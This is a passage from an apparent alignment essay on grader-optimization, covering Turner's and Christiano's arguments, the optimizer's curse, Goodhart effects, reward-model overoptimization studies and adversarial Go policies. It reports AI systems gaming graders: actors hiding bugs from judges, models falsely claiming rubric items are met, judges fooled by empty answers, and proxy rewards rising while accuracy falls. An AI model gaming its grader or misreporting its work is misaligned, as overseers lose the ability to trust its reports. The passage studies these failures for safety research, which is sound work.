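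Christiano imagines a real network as a fragmented mind, with many parts that resemble beliefs and many that resemble optimization. He does not expect its beliefs and desires to be kept separate. Developers might not find any single goal to replace in such a network.

### The proposals that use a grader

Turner's criticism applies to some of the well-known alignment proposals and not to others, because their designers use the grade in different ways.

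An approval-directed agent takes the action it expects its overseer to rate highest. In his original proposal, Christiano argued that if the agent were smarter than the overseer expected, the only problem would be that it couldn't use all its intelligence to devise excellent plans, and that developers could fix this by experiment. Turner disagrees on his website, TurnTrout. He grants that the agent searches only over actions, which are far fewer than plans, and that it should rarely fool its overseer if it has only a few actions to choose from. But if an action can be three paragraphs of English, he expects a smart agent to find text that exploits the overseer's errors. Even 200 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10^800 sequences, although nearly all are nonsense.

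Reward modelling trains an AI with rewards from a learned grader. In recursive reward modelling, developers first train AI assistants on easier tasks, such as finding errors in a budget. People then use these assistants to judge another AI on a harder task, such as planning a factory. That AI can then help them judge still harder work.

Iterated amplification also builds up the judges' abilities in rounds. A person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of an AI, and developers train a new AI to do as well as the whole team. Suppose the person works for an hour and each of ten copies contributes as much as a person could in an hour. The team's answer then reflects 11 hours of work. If the new AI fully matched the team, ten copies of it would contribute 110 hours in the next round, and the person's own hour would bring the total to 111. Developers can train each new AI to imitate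 the team's answers or train it on the team's ratings of its actions. Turner objects to training on ratings if the designers want the AI to care about the ratings for their own sake.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides who wins. The judge doesn't need to check a whole plan if one debater can point to the step where it goes wrong. If one debater claimed that the zirconia factory makes diamonds, for instance, the other could show the judge an order for zirconium oxide. The judge's decision is the grade, and it serves as a reward in training. But the argument that debate brings out the truth is about debaters who try to win, and those debaters do aim at the grade.

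Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting an AI to tell people what it knows, even where they can't check. An AI that builds a village in front of the camera has to know what is outside the picture. Researchers want to train a reporter, a part of the AI that answers questions from this knowledge instead of predicting what a person watching the video would say. Developers could use the reporter's answers to reward an AI in training. They could also have an AI search for a plan that will lead the reporter to say the diamond is in the room. Turner lists the second use among the schemes he wants researchers to give up.

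Indirect normativity leaves the question of what is good to an idealized process, such as the judgment of a wiser and better-informed humanity. Turner objects to some versions of it but not others, as with iterated amplification.

| Proposal | Who or what grades | What receives the grade | Does the agent aim at the grade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-directed agent | An overseer, whose rating the agent usually predicts | Each possible action | Yes, so the criticism applies, though with little force if there are few actions |
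| Reward modelling | A network that has learned from human or AI judgments | An output or episode | No, the grade only trains it |
| Recursive reward modelling | People with AI assistants | An output on a harder task | No, the grade only trains it |
| Iterated amplification | A person working with copies of an AI | An answer or action | Only in versions where designers want it to care about the team's ratings |
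| Debate | A human or AI judge | The debaters' arguments | The grade trains the debaters, but the criticism applies to debaters whose aim is to win |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | A reporter that answers from the AI's own knowledge | The predicted result of a plan | Yes if the agent searches for plans that get a good report, no if reports only supply reward |
| Indirect normativity | An idealized humanity or similar process | A plan or a possible future | Yes if it maximizes the ideal judges' ratings, no if it only follows their recommendation |

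The last column describes what the designers intend. An agent trained with a reward model might still come to care about the reward model's scores, but that would be a failure of the proposal.

Turner calls debate and recursive reward modelling very complicated ways to supply reward. He thinks it makes little sense to argue about them while nobody can say what values an AI would learn from a simple scheme, such as rewarding the AI whenever it makes a person smile.

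### Judges, rubrics and verifiers in training

Developers of language models in 2025 and 2026 also separate the system that produces an answer from the system that scores it. For some tasks they use a verifier, a program that checks answers automatically, for example by running code against tests or comparing a math answer with the known solution.

Most requests have no such check, so a second language model may score the answers. Developers can give it a rubric, a written list of criteria, each worth a set number of points. For example, a rubric for a question about sudden chest pain might give 5 points for telling the person to call an ambulance, 3 for explaining the warning signs and 2 for plain language. A plainly worded answer that tells the person to call an ambulance but omits the warning signs earns 7 out of 10 points. Training can then use 0.7 as the reward R in a policy-gradient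 update.

A rubric narrows the judge's task to checking whether the answer contains each item, rather than deciding how good the answer is overall. Developers can also rewrite a rubric without replacing the model they are training, which is one of the practical advantages Christiano's division was meant to provide. The division's limits still apply, because a verifier is reliable only where somebody can write the test, and a rubric covers only what its writers thought of.

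All of this is training with a grader, which Turner doesn't object to in itself.

### When the actor knows how the judge works

In Leike's example, a second model helps reviewers by pointing out bugs, and nothing suggests that the first model hid them. But an actor that aims for a high grade has a reason to hide bugs where they are hard to find.

The difference can be large even with a very good judge. Suppose a judge approves every good plan and only one bad plan in a thousand. If an actor proposes plans without regard to the judge's mistakes, and one in ten of its plans is good, then fewer than one in a hundred approved plans will be bad. If the actor instead favors the bad plans that the judge approves, every approved plan may be bad, even though the judge is just as accurate as before.

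Turner makes this objection about plans that people couldn't have devised themselves. He claims that when they try to check the outcomes of such plans, the actor will exploit their errors. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor. These are personal estimates, but they show that he doesn't expect judging to keep its advantage over devising when the actor looks for the judge's errors.

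How much the actor looks for the grader's errors depends on what the grade is used for. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) considers AI helpers that people use to supervise a main system. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper if the helper supplies its training signal, or if the main system understands its own situation. It is less likely to exploit a helper whose output has little to do with its goal, such as a tool that examines a network for signs of an internal search. The main system's resources also matter, because finding an exploit takes computation.

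This complicates the last column of the table. An agent that is only trained on a grade doesn't plan to fool the grader, but training still reinforces any answer that scores well, including those the grader scores highly by mistake. Iterated amplification may have an advantage because developers might be able to control the optimization to avoid inputs likely to fool the helper.

### Whether supervisors improve along with actors

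Advocates can answer that the judge can have help. In a December 2022 debate with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI company that was working on alignment, Christiano described a simple version of the plan. Developers take a random sample of the actor's decisions, and people grade them with the help of a supervisor, an AI that answers questions about what each decision would lead to. If this works well enough, any action that the actor knows people would dislike on reflection will predictably get a low reward. Training will then select an actor that tries to produce good actions.

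Alfour replied with a thought experiment. Suppose people and their supervisor can judge a plan's consequences up to a day ahead, and the actor learns to avoid plans that turn out badly within a day. The actor then gains the ability to plan years ahead. It proposes a plan that does its damage much later, and they approve it.

Christiano thought the story left out the crucial step, which is how the actor learned to plan years ahead without having carried out plans that lasted for years. He didn't call the story wrong, but he asked Alfour to name a way the actor could learn this that wouldn't also teach the supervisor to see years ahead.

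Alfour suggested that the actor might learn from the world, such as by searching the internet for teaching techniques and trying ten before finding one that worked. Christiano answered that the supervisor would learn from the same attempts. In his version, the actor and the supervisor are parts of a single network and see the same data. The actor earns a reward when people, with the supervisor's help, approve of the consequences of its plans, while the supervisor earns one when people consider its answers accurate. If the actor proposes using a calculator, the supervisor can help people decide beforehand whether that is a good idea, and the actor and the supervisor both see the result.

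Alfour then raised a different worry, that the actor might come to rely so heavily on outside tools, or on other AI systems it had built, that its own beliefs no longer explained much of what the larger system did. Christiano thought this moved the problem to the next system without showing why it was hard. People are trying to align an AI that is smarter than they are, and that AI would face a similar task with its successor. Christiano argued that if the AI's task is hopeless, the reason can't just be that the successor will build yet another system. Alfour replied that machine-learning systems could change much faster than human culture does, and Christiano replied that they could also learn to deal with such changes faster. They ran out of time before settling this.

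Christiano's answer makes Alfour's original story less likely, because an actor that shares a network with its supervisor can't easily learn things the supervisor can't access. The supervisor also has to use that knowledge in its answers. Christiano hoped that training would produce this, since reporting what the actor implicitly believes is one way for the supervisor to give accurate answers. But he told Alfour that his own work focused on cases where the actor understands a plan's consequences and the supervisor's answers leave them out.

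## The outer task: a grader that stays accurate when plans are chosen to please it

As in the zirconia factory example, a grader can be right about nearly every plan and wrong about the one the actor picks. So how often the grader is wrong matters less than which plans it is wrong about and how hard the actor searches for plans that score highly.

### Why the highest grade is usually too high

Suppose a grader makes only random errors and overrates plans as often as it underrates them. The plan with the highest grade will still usually turn out worse than its grade, because a plan is more likely to come first if the grader overrated it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decision analysts, who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. A 2026 blog post, also titled *The optimizer's curse*, credits Smith and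 Winkler with the term.

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes an example from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Every option is worth 0, and the errors in the estimates average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three estimates is then about 0.85 on average, and the highest of thirty is about 2.

The overestimate shrinks when the options differ in true value. Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to* the paper gives figures for three options. When the options are equally good, the overestimate is 0.85 and the analyst picks each one a third of the time. When their true values are one standard deviation of the error apart, the overestimate falls to 0.54 and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98%.

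An actor chooses from a great many plans of varying value. A small model of this situation is

G = V + E,

where V is a plan's true value, E is the grader's error and G is the grade. V and E are independent, and each follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A value of 0 here means an average plan, not a worthless one.

Suppose the actor looks at 1,000 plans and picks the one with the highest grade. V and E are independent, so their variances add, giving G a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the highest grade is on average 1.41 times that, or about 4.6. G is the sum of V and E, which have the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of a high grade. The chosen plan therefore has an expected true value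 of about 2.3, and the grader overrates it by the same amount on average.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. For independent normal V and E with means of 0, the expected value of a plan with grade g is

g · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)).

If the error has a standard deviation of 3, its variance is 9, and only a tenth of a high grade reflects value. The best of 1,000 plans then has a grade of about 10.2 and a true value of about 1.0. Using the worse grader more than doubles the chosen plan's grade and cuts its true value by more than half.

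| Plans considered | Grade of the top plan (error spread 1) | Its true value | Grade of the top plan (error spread 3) | Its true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 15.4 | 1.5 |

As the actor considers more plans, the grader overestimates the top-graded plan by more, but that plan's actual value also grows. Errors of this kind waste much of the actor's search, but they don't direct it toward plans that work against the designers' goals. The optimizer's curse alone is therefore a reason to distrust the top grade, but not to expect a bad plan.

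Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the analyst already knew about such options. In the model with equal spreads, this means halving every grade, so the same plan still ranks first. The correction changes the choice only when some grades are less reliable than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels have random errors of up to about 20, and the highest is 60. Someone who trusts the labels takes the box labeled 60 and gets 45 coins, while someone who allows for the errors takes the box with 50. This works only if the chooser knows how unreliable each label is.

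### When searching harder stops helping

The model above relies on the normal distribution, which makes very large errors extremely rare. A plan with a grade of 10 could have a value of 5 and an error of 5, or a value of 0 and an error of 10. If value and error both have a standard deviation of 1, the first combination is about 70 billion times as likely as the second.

Suppose instead that the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, for any x greater than 1. An error above 10 then occurs in one plan out of 1,000, while a value above 5 together with an error above 5 occurs in about two plans out of a billion. So a plan graded 10 is almost always an ordinary plan with a huge error. Searching more plans makes this worse. Going from 1,000 plans to a million raises the largest error from roughly 10 to roughly 100, but raises the highest true value only from 3.2 to 4.9.

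This error distribution is heavy-tailed, which means the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential e^(−tx). Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the error is heavy-tailed, the expected value of a plan graded above some threshold can fall back to that of a randomly chosen plan as the threshold rises. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

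The theorem requires the error to be independent of the value, and the value to have a finite average. The error must also be heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense, so that when two errors have a very large sum, one of them almost always accounts for it. Large values must be sufficiently rarer than large errors. In contrast, Kwa and colleagues also proved that the expected value grows without limit as the threshold rises if the error is independent of the value, the chance of a large error falls faster than any exponential, and the value has no upper limit.

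The condition on large values matters for plans like those of the diamond AI. A grader might predict a factory's output by multiplying the number of presses, the output of each press and the years of operation. The errors in these estimates multiply too, which tends to produce a heavy tail. But the true outputs of different plans are also products of many factors, so they may be just as heavy-tailed, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. If the base-10 logarithms of output and error are both standard normal, the earlier arithmetic holds for the logarithms. The best of 1,000 plans then gets a grade about 40,000 times that of a typical plan. The grader overestimates its output by a factor of about 200, but the plan still produces about 200 times as many diamonds as a typical one.

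*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the case where value has an upper limit, as it does for an answer that is either right or wrong. If the errors are independent and normal, the expected value approaches the maximum as the search gets longer. If the chance of a large error falls exactly exponentially, the expected value levels off somewhere between the average and the maximum. If the errors are heavy-tailed, it returns to the average.

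The top-graded plan can be worse than the average plan if the grader is less reliable about bad plans than about good ones. Suppose the grader's errors are normally distributed with mean zero. There are 1,000 sound plans with a value of 1 and an error standard deviation of 1, and 1,000 unsound plans with a value of −1 and an error standard deviation of 3. The highest grade is about 4.2 among the sound plans and about 8.7 among the unsound ones. An actor that picks the top-graded plan will therefore almost always pick an unsound one, while an actor that picks at random will do so only half the time. Gui and colleagues prove that normal errors can have this effect when they vary most among low-value options. A learned grader could easily have such errors, since it has seen few examples of strange plans and most strange plans are bad.

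Capping the grades doesn't necessarily help. An actor that takes the argmax uses only the order of the grades, so it chooses the same plan if designers compress all the grades into a range from 0 to 10 without changing their order.

### Rare flaws and directed search

Many errors are less like random noise and more like the mistake about zirconia. The grader is accurate until a plan has some particular feature, and then it is far too generous. Suppose that one plan in a million has such a feature and gets a higher grade than any honest plan. An actor that draws N plans at random will come across at least one of them with probability

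1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N.

This is 0.1% for 1,000 plans, 63% for a million, and 99.995% for ten million. A grader that is safe in practice with an actor that considers 1,000 plans is therefore almost certain to fail with one that considers ten million.

Tests will not reveal such a flaw unless they search about as hard as the actor will. Gui and colleagues prove that if two sets of grades differ only in the top fraction δ of options, the expected values of the best of N options differ by at most N·δ times the range of possible values. With δ at one in a million and N at 1,000, this bound is 0.1% of the range. They also warn that no finite set of answers can show that selecting from a larger set will keep improving the result. In their simulations, one kind of heavy-tailed error should eventually have brought the result back to average, but the result was still improving at 512 options, the most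 they tried.

The figures for N assume that the actor draws blindly. Suppose the flaw depends on twenty yes-or-no features of a plan, all of which have to be right. There are 2^20 combinations, so a blind actor needs about a million draws. If each correct feature raises the grade slightly, an actor can change one feature at a time, keep the changes that help, and find the flaw after about 21 gradings. This method fails if the grade doesn't change until all twenty features are right, but an actor that understands how the grader works can still write down the right combination at once. So the number of plans an actor considers is a poor measure of the danger unless we also know how it comes up with them.

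Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, first by sampling tens of thousands of texts. The rewards mostly looked normal or at least light-tailed, though one sample was unclear. Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also ran an algorithm that edits a text step by step to raise its reward. Its best text scored about 2.2, compared with about 0.3 for ordinary output, and a language model would almost never have written it. These results are mildly reassuring about the two models, but there were more than 10^2000 possible texts, and the researchers say they can't rule out that a stronger search would find much higher rewards.

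### Reward models under pressure

By 2022, developers knew that training a system too hard against a reward model eventually made it worse. They had seldom measured the effect carefully, because doing so takes a great many human judgments. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a large reward model, the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to compare pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of these comparisons. The gold model had 6 billion weights, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. In terms of the diamond example, the proxy supplies G and the gold model supplies V.

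They then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. They measured how far each method had moved from the original model using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

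For best-of-n, the divergence has an exact formula. Take an answer that scores higher than a fraction u of all the answers the model might give. It wins if the other n − 1 answers all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1). Any of the n draws could be the winner, so selection makes this answer n·u^(n−1) times as likely as before. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners. The logarithm of u averages −1/n among them, and so the divergence is

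log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Sixty times as many answers don't even double the distance.

With d as the square root of the divergence, two curves fitted the gold score R well:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve at d = e^(α/β − 1). With made-up coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n would peak at a distance of 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. It would fall back to its starting level at a distance of 5, or about 200 billion answers.

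Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores. A larger language model didn't exploit the proxy more than a smaller one, since the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for a model with 6 billion weights as for one with 1.2 billion. The researchers compared only these two sizes, so this is weak evidence that more capable actors do no extra harm.

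The optimizer's curse alone can't explain the fall in the gold score, because with independent normal errors the true value would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops being useful. Kwa and colleagues also suspect that the errors depend on the true value, and they use an example to show how little dependence it takes. In it, a grader is perfectly accurate about very good and very bad plans and makes random errors only about middling ones. Its errors average zero at every level of value, yet the plans with the very highest grades are all middling, because only middling plans can be overrated.

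Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy design with a gold model of 70 billion weights to study how much the amount of data matters. They proved a limit on how much any method can improve on the original model:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, K is the KL divergence that the developers allow, and σ is the spread of true values. Even with unlimited divergence, the limit grows only with the square root of the logarithm of M. If 2pM is 1,000, doubling the limit requires increasing 2pM to about 10^12.

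In the experiment, Aouad and colleagues varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the experiment hardly distinguishes the two, but it is clear evidence against faster growth. Collecting more judgments improves a grader, but very slowly. The proof assumes that the values of different answers are independent and normally distributed, so a grader could do better than the limit suggests if human judgments about one kind of answer carry over to another.

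Picking the highest-scoring of a few dozen answers seldom causes trouble. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a task and a learned reward model, with 32 answers to each prompt. Failures at the top of the ranking were rare and occurred only in code generation. They produced a clearer failure by giving one reward model the answers to 500 mathematics problems without the problems. Accuracy then peaked with the highest-scoring of 4 answers and was 6 percentage points lower with the highest-scoring of 256. When the problems were included, they found no statistically reliable decline.

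The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a proof that the rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of best-of-n methods. This needn't conflict with the rare failures among 32 answers, since the fall may begin only with far more answers. The survey also describes reward models that reason before scoring. They beat simpler reward models on validation tests, but their advantage shrinks and often reverses once a system trains against them. A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers is evidently a poor predictor of how it will perform under optimization.

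Training against a grader can do much more damage than using it to select from a few answers. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose proxy reward rose during training while its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. The model went from right to wrong on 141 examples and from wrong to right on only 4. Its answers also became 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

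### Model judges and rubrics

A language model that judges answers can miss obvious failures, even though it can read and reason. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, were surprisingly likely to approve answers with almost no content. In one training run in *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), 200 of the 216 wrong answers that a judge approved were empty.

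These particular failures are fairly easy to reduce. Specially trained judges approved almost none of the minimal answers in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, the average number of wrong approvals over ten runs fell from 655 to 42 with a hardened judge. In one of these runs, the answers it still wrongly approved were coherent but incorrect mathematics. A developer who skims a few answers will notice if they are empty, but has to know some mathematics to spot a plausible wrong proof.

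A judge may credit a rubric item that the answer doesn't satisfy, or the rubric may leave out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these two problems by using a strong judge to train a model on medical questions. Other strong judges then compared the trained model with the original. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. Better checking evidently couldn't make up for what the rubric left out. However, the judges without a rubric were also language models, so the result shows that two kinds of grader disagree but doesn't directly measure how well the answers would have served patients.

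According to *Rubric Dropout* (2026), earlier methods that train on rubric scores optimize against one fixed rubric for each prompt. A quality missing from that rubric therefore never earns a reward during training.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes one way a rubric score can rise without better work. During training, a model increasingly claimed that its answers met the rubric, even when the derivation or explanation that the prompt asked for was missing. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, all eight of the model's answers received full marks on 41.2% of prompts. Because those answers had the same score, the rubric couldn't be used to train the model toward the better ones.

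A model can learn to falsely claim that its work is complete even if it isn't aiming for a high score, because a false claim scores as well as complete work if the grader accepts it. An actor that did aim for a high score could learn to do this faster by working out in advance what the grader would accept.

### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Go offers a test of whether a grader far more capable than these would be harder to fool, because Go programs play much better than people and their skill is easy to measure. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

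The adversaries win by leading KataGo into positions where it makes serious blunders, not by playing Go well. Human experts can learn the method and use it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. It also works against other superhuman Go programs, which suggests that the weakness isn't unique to KataGo.

Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences: training the program on hand-constructed positions, training it repeatedly against new adversaries, and changing the design of its network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none held against newly trained adversaries. Most of the new attacks were cyclic attacks, like the old ones. The defended programs had apparently learned to handle particular examples without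 learning what the examples had in common.

KataGo resembles a grader in one respect, which is that adversaries beat it by creating positions it misjudges, much as an actor might look for plans that a grader misjudges. KataGo was far stronger than these adversaries at ordinary Go, but its skill didn't make it robust to them.

Grading plans is easier than playing Go in one way and harder in another. A grader can give a low grade to any plan unlike those it was trained on, although it will then reject some good plans too, whereas a Go program has to move in whatever position it faces. But Go has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, so developers can generate as many correctly scored games as their computing power allows. Tseng and colleagues consider it one of the more favorable settings for robustness. Developers training a grader for real-world plans have far fewer correctly scored examples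 to use.

### From answers and games to long plans

The experiments mostly involve single answers or games, whose true value researchers can check soon afterwards. A mathematics problem has a known solution, and a gold model can score any text. Researchers can't check a ten-year plan this way when the actor must choose, and they would need decades to plot the true value of such plans against the amount of search.

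Longer plans also give a grader more chances to make mistakes. If it misjudges one step in 1,000 and its errors are independent, a plan of 50 steps will contain a misjudged step about 5% of the time. Many such mistakes would be harmless, and a long plan contains more clues that something is wrong. The experiments on short answers don't show whether the extra mistakes or the extra clues would matter more.

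Most of them also test fairly weak kinds of search. Best-of-n draws its samples without using the grader's scores to guide them, and a model in reinforcement learning builds on whatever has scored well so far. Gao and colleagues didn't think their models could deliberately manipulate a proxy, and they warned that their curves might not hold for models that can. The Go adversaries come closer to an actor that looks for its grader's mistakes, because they trained against one particular opponent, which they beat almost every time.

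Researchers still dispute whether people can train a grader robust enough for long plans. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) that, under certain conditions, a safe objective for a very capable agent would have to contain an impractical amount of information about what people want. Their main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. They extend it to outcomes that fall into groups of equal value, but leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work.

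## The inner task: training an actor that aims at the grade

However good the grader is, designers still have to train an actor that aims at its grades, and the requirements are demanding. The actor must have some internal representation of the grader, because it can't aim at a score it has no concept of. It must care about the score whenever it plans, even in situations unlike any in its training. An actor that aimed at grades when designing a diamond factory but not when hiring the staff would pick a good design and then hire by some other standard. The actor must also care about little else, since any other strong aim could lead it to a plan with a lower grade.

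The actor must also aim at G(p) itself, not at a number in the computer's memory. An actor that wanted the number might tamper with the computer even if G gave that plan a zero, so an actor can care strongly about scores and still fail the inner task.

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner writes that he doesn't know what such an actor's thinking should look like, and that most descriptions stop at saying it "cares about optimizing the outer objective". He also quotes a comment by Charles Foster, who argues that if we explain an agent's decisions by a smaller agent inside it that consults an evaluating module, we still have to explain how the smaller agent decides to consult the module and what to do with the answer. Some part of the network must eventually make decisions without consulting a grader, so Foster asks why we shouldn't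 explain the whole agent that way.

### What a reward strengthens

The reward in a policy-gradient update only sets the size of the step, as the robot at the fork in the path showed. Which weights change depends on what was going on in the network when it acted. To see this, suppose the robot decides whether to go left by combining three signals, each of which is either 0 or 1:

- d is 1 if it recognizes a diamond on the left
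- b is 1 if it sees something bright on the left
- g is 1 if it expects the grader to score going left highly

Each signal has a weight, and the robot goes left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where

z = w_d · d + w_b · b + w_g · g.

For this policy, the gradient for each weight is the signal multiplied by the probability of not going left.

Suppose all three weights are 0.2, and there is a bright diamond on the left. The robot has no concept of a grader, so g is 0. Then z is 0.4, and the robot goes left with probability 0.60. It goes left and earns a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 1, w_d and w_b each rise by 0.40, and the robot will go left with probability 0.77 next time. The reward came from a grader, but it didn't make the robot care more about graders. The weight w_g stays at 0.2, because no expectation about the grade contributed to the decision.

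Now suppose the robot does expect a high grade, so that g is 1 as well. All three weights then rise by 0.35. The update strengthens the robot's interest in diamonds, bright things and grades, and nothing in the formula distinguishes the interest the designers intended from the other two.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) claims that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value their reward signal intrinsically and primarily. Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and those grooves need not have anything to do with reward. He gives the example of an untrained agent that is rewarded for putting away trash in a blue room. Reward and blue walls both accompany every success, so he asks why the agent would learn to act for the sake of reward any more than for the sake of blue walls.

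He has since conceded that language models differ from the agents he had in mind. Language models are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward can already be present when the first reward arrives, which corresponds to g = 1 in the example.

### Three agents with the same training record

If every training episode offers a choice between bright diamonds and gravel, an agent that aims for high grades, one that aims for diamonds and one that aims for bright stones will all take the diamonds and earn the same rewards. Their behavior differs only when the choices change. The table is based on the grader that counts cubic zirconia as diamond, assuming it scores glass and uncut diamonds correctly. Uncut diamonds are dull, while cut glass and cut zirconia are bright.

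| Choice | Wants high grades | Wants diamonds | Wants bright stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cut diamonds or ten lumps of gravel | Diamonds | Diamonds | Diamonds |
| Ten uncut diamonds or fifty pieces of cut glass | Diamonds | Diamonds | Glass |
| Ten uncut diamonds or fifty cut zirconias | Zirconias | Diamonds | Zirconias |

Developers can use the glass to get rid of the agent that wants bright stones. If they add this choice to training, that agent earns nothing while the other two earn rewards, and further updates will weaken its interest in brightness.

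They can't get rid of the agent that wants grades in the same way. The reward comes from the grader, so whenever the plan with the highest grade isn't the one that makes the most diamonds, the agent that follows the grades earns more. In the last row it earns 50, while the agent that wants diamonds earns 10. A perfect grader wouldn't separate them either, because the two agents would then always make the same choices. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about real models. The usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong thing is to train it on a wider range of cases, but a model that correctly predicts what the grader will score highly will do well on those too.

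Every mistake the grader makes in training pushes the agent toward caring about grades, which helps designers who want a grader-optimizer. But the push is weaker when mistakes are rarer, and a designer who has nearly solved the outer task will have a grader that makes very few. In episodes without mistakes, training rewards caring about diamonds just as much as caring about grades.

### The argument from human values

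Turner thinks that making an agent care precisely and exclusively about a grading procedure is unnecessary, very hard and unnatural. He considers it unnecessary because a reward function can give an agent good values without describing them, as a chisel can shape a statue without resembling it. He quotes David Udell, who compares training an agent this way to a strange way of raising a child, in which parents make sure that even a young genius could never excel at anything in a way they would regret. Ordinary parents can encourage things in a small child that they wouldn't want an adult to pursue to the limit.

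Turner also sees no reason why an agent should want only one thing. Someone who likes both apples and bananas can buy them on the same trip to the store. An AI that cared strongly about both people and paperclips would look for plans that protected people and made paperclips. This relaxes the requirement considerably but doesn't remove it, because he accepts that a weak value can lose out. A person who avoids spiders may decide the habit is silly and go to therapy to get rid of it, and an AI might treat a weak concern for people the same way.

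Turner's argument that inner alignment is unnatural starts from the human brain, which contains circuits that respond to things like sugar and reinforce the behaviour that led to them. If learning from reward naturally produced inner alignment, people would mostly want these circuits to fire, or at least want the things that set them off. He argues that they don't. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is acting on loyalty that past rewards helped to form. He isn't seeking the most reliable way to activate any part of his reward system.

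By the standard definition, the soldier's loyalty is a failure of inner alignment, since it doesn't match the criterion that trained him. Turner says the same about caring for one's family and about altruism. He concludes that human values have only arisen through failures of inner alignment, so researchers who insist on solving inner alignment rule out the only process known to have produced them. Quintin Pope, whose ideas Turner drew on, suggests that researchers should instead try to arrange a failure that leaves an AI with values compatible with ours.

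Turner argues that the human case is evidence against inner alignment, because if inner alignment were a good way to produce human values, we would have been more likely to see them arise that way. He holds to this despite the obvious reply that AI needn't acquire values as people do, just as aircraft don't flap their wings. He puts the evidence at about one bit, which doubles the odds against inner alignment. Someone who began at even odds would end at two to one against, and someone who was 90% confident in inner alignment would still be about 82% confident. This is a modest claim compared with his general confidence that the approach is doomed.

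Another of his examples partly counts against his argument. Doctors placed an electrode in the brain of a woman with chronic pain and gave her a device with a button to control the current. She found the stimulation extremely pleasurable, spent whole days pressing the button, neglected her family and developed an open sore on her finger. Turner tells the story to show that human reward circuits would make a terrible objective. But it also suggests that a person with ordinary values can start seeking a reward directly once they have an easy way to get it. Most people never have such a button, so their behaviour is weaker evidence of what a trained agent would do if it had one.

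A language model also begins reinforcement learning already knowing a good deal about how developers train such models, whereas children grow attached to their families years before they hear of reward circuits, if they ever do. The human evidence is therefore weakest for the systems that developers actually build.

### Why training might favour an interest in scores

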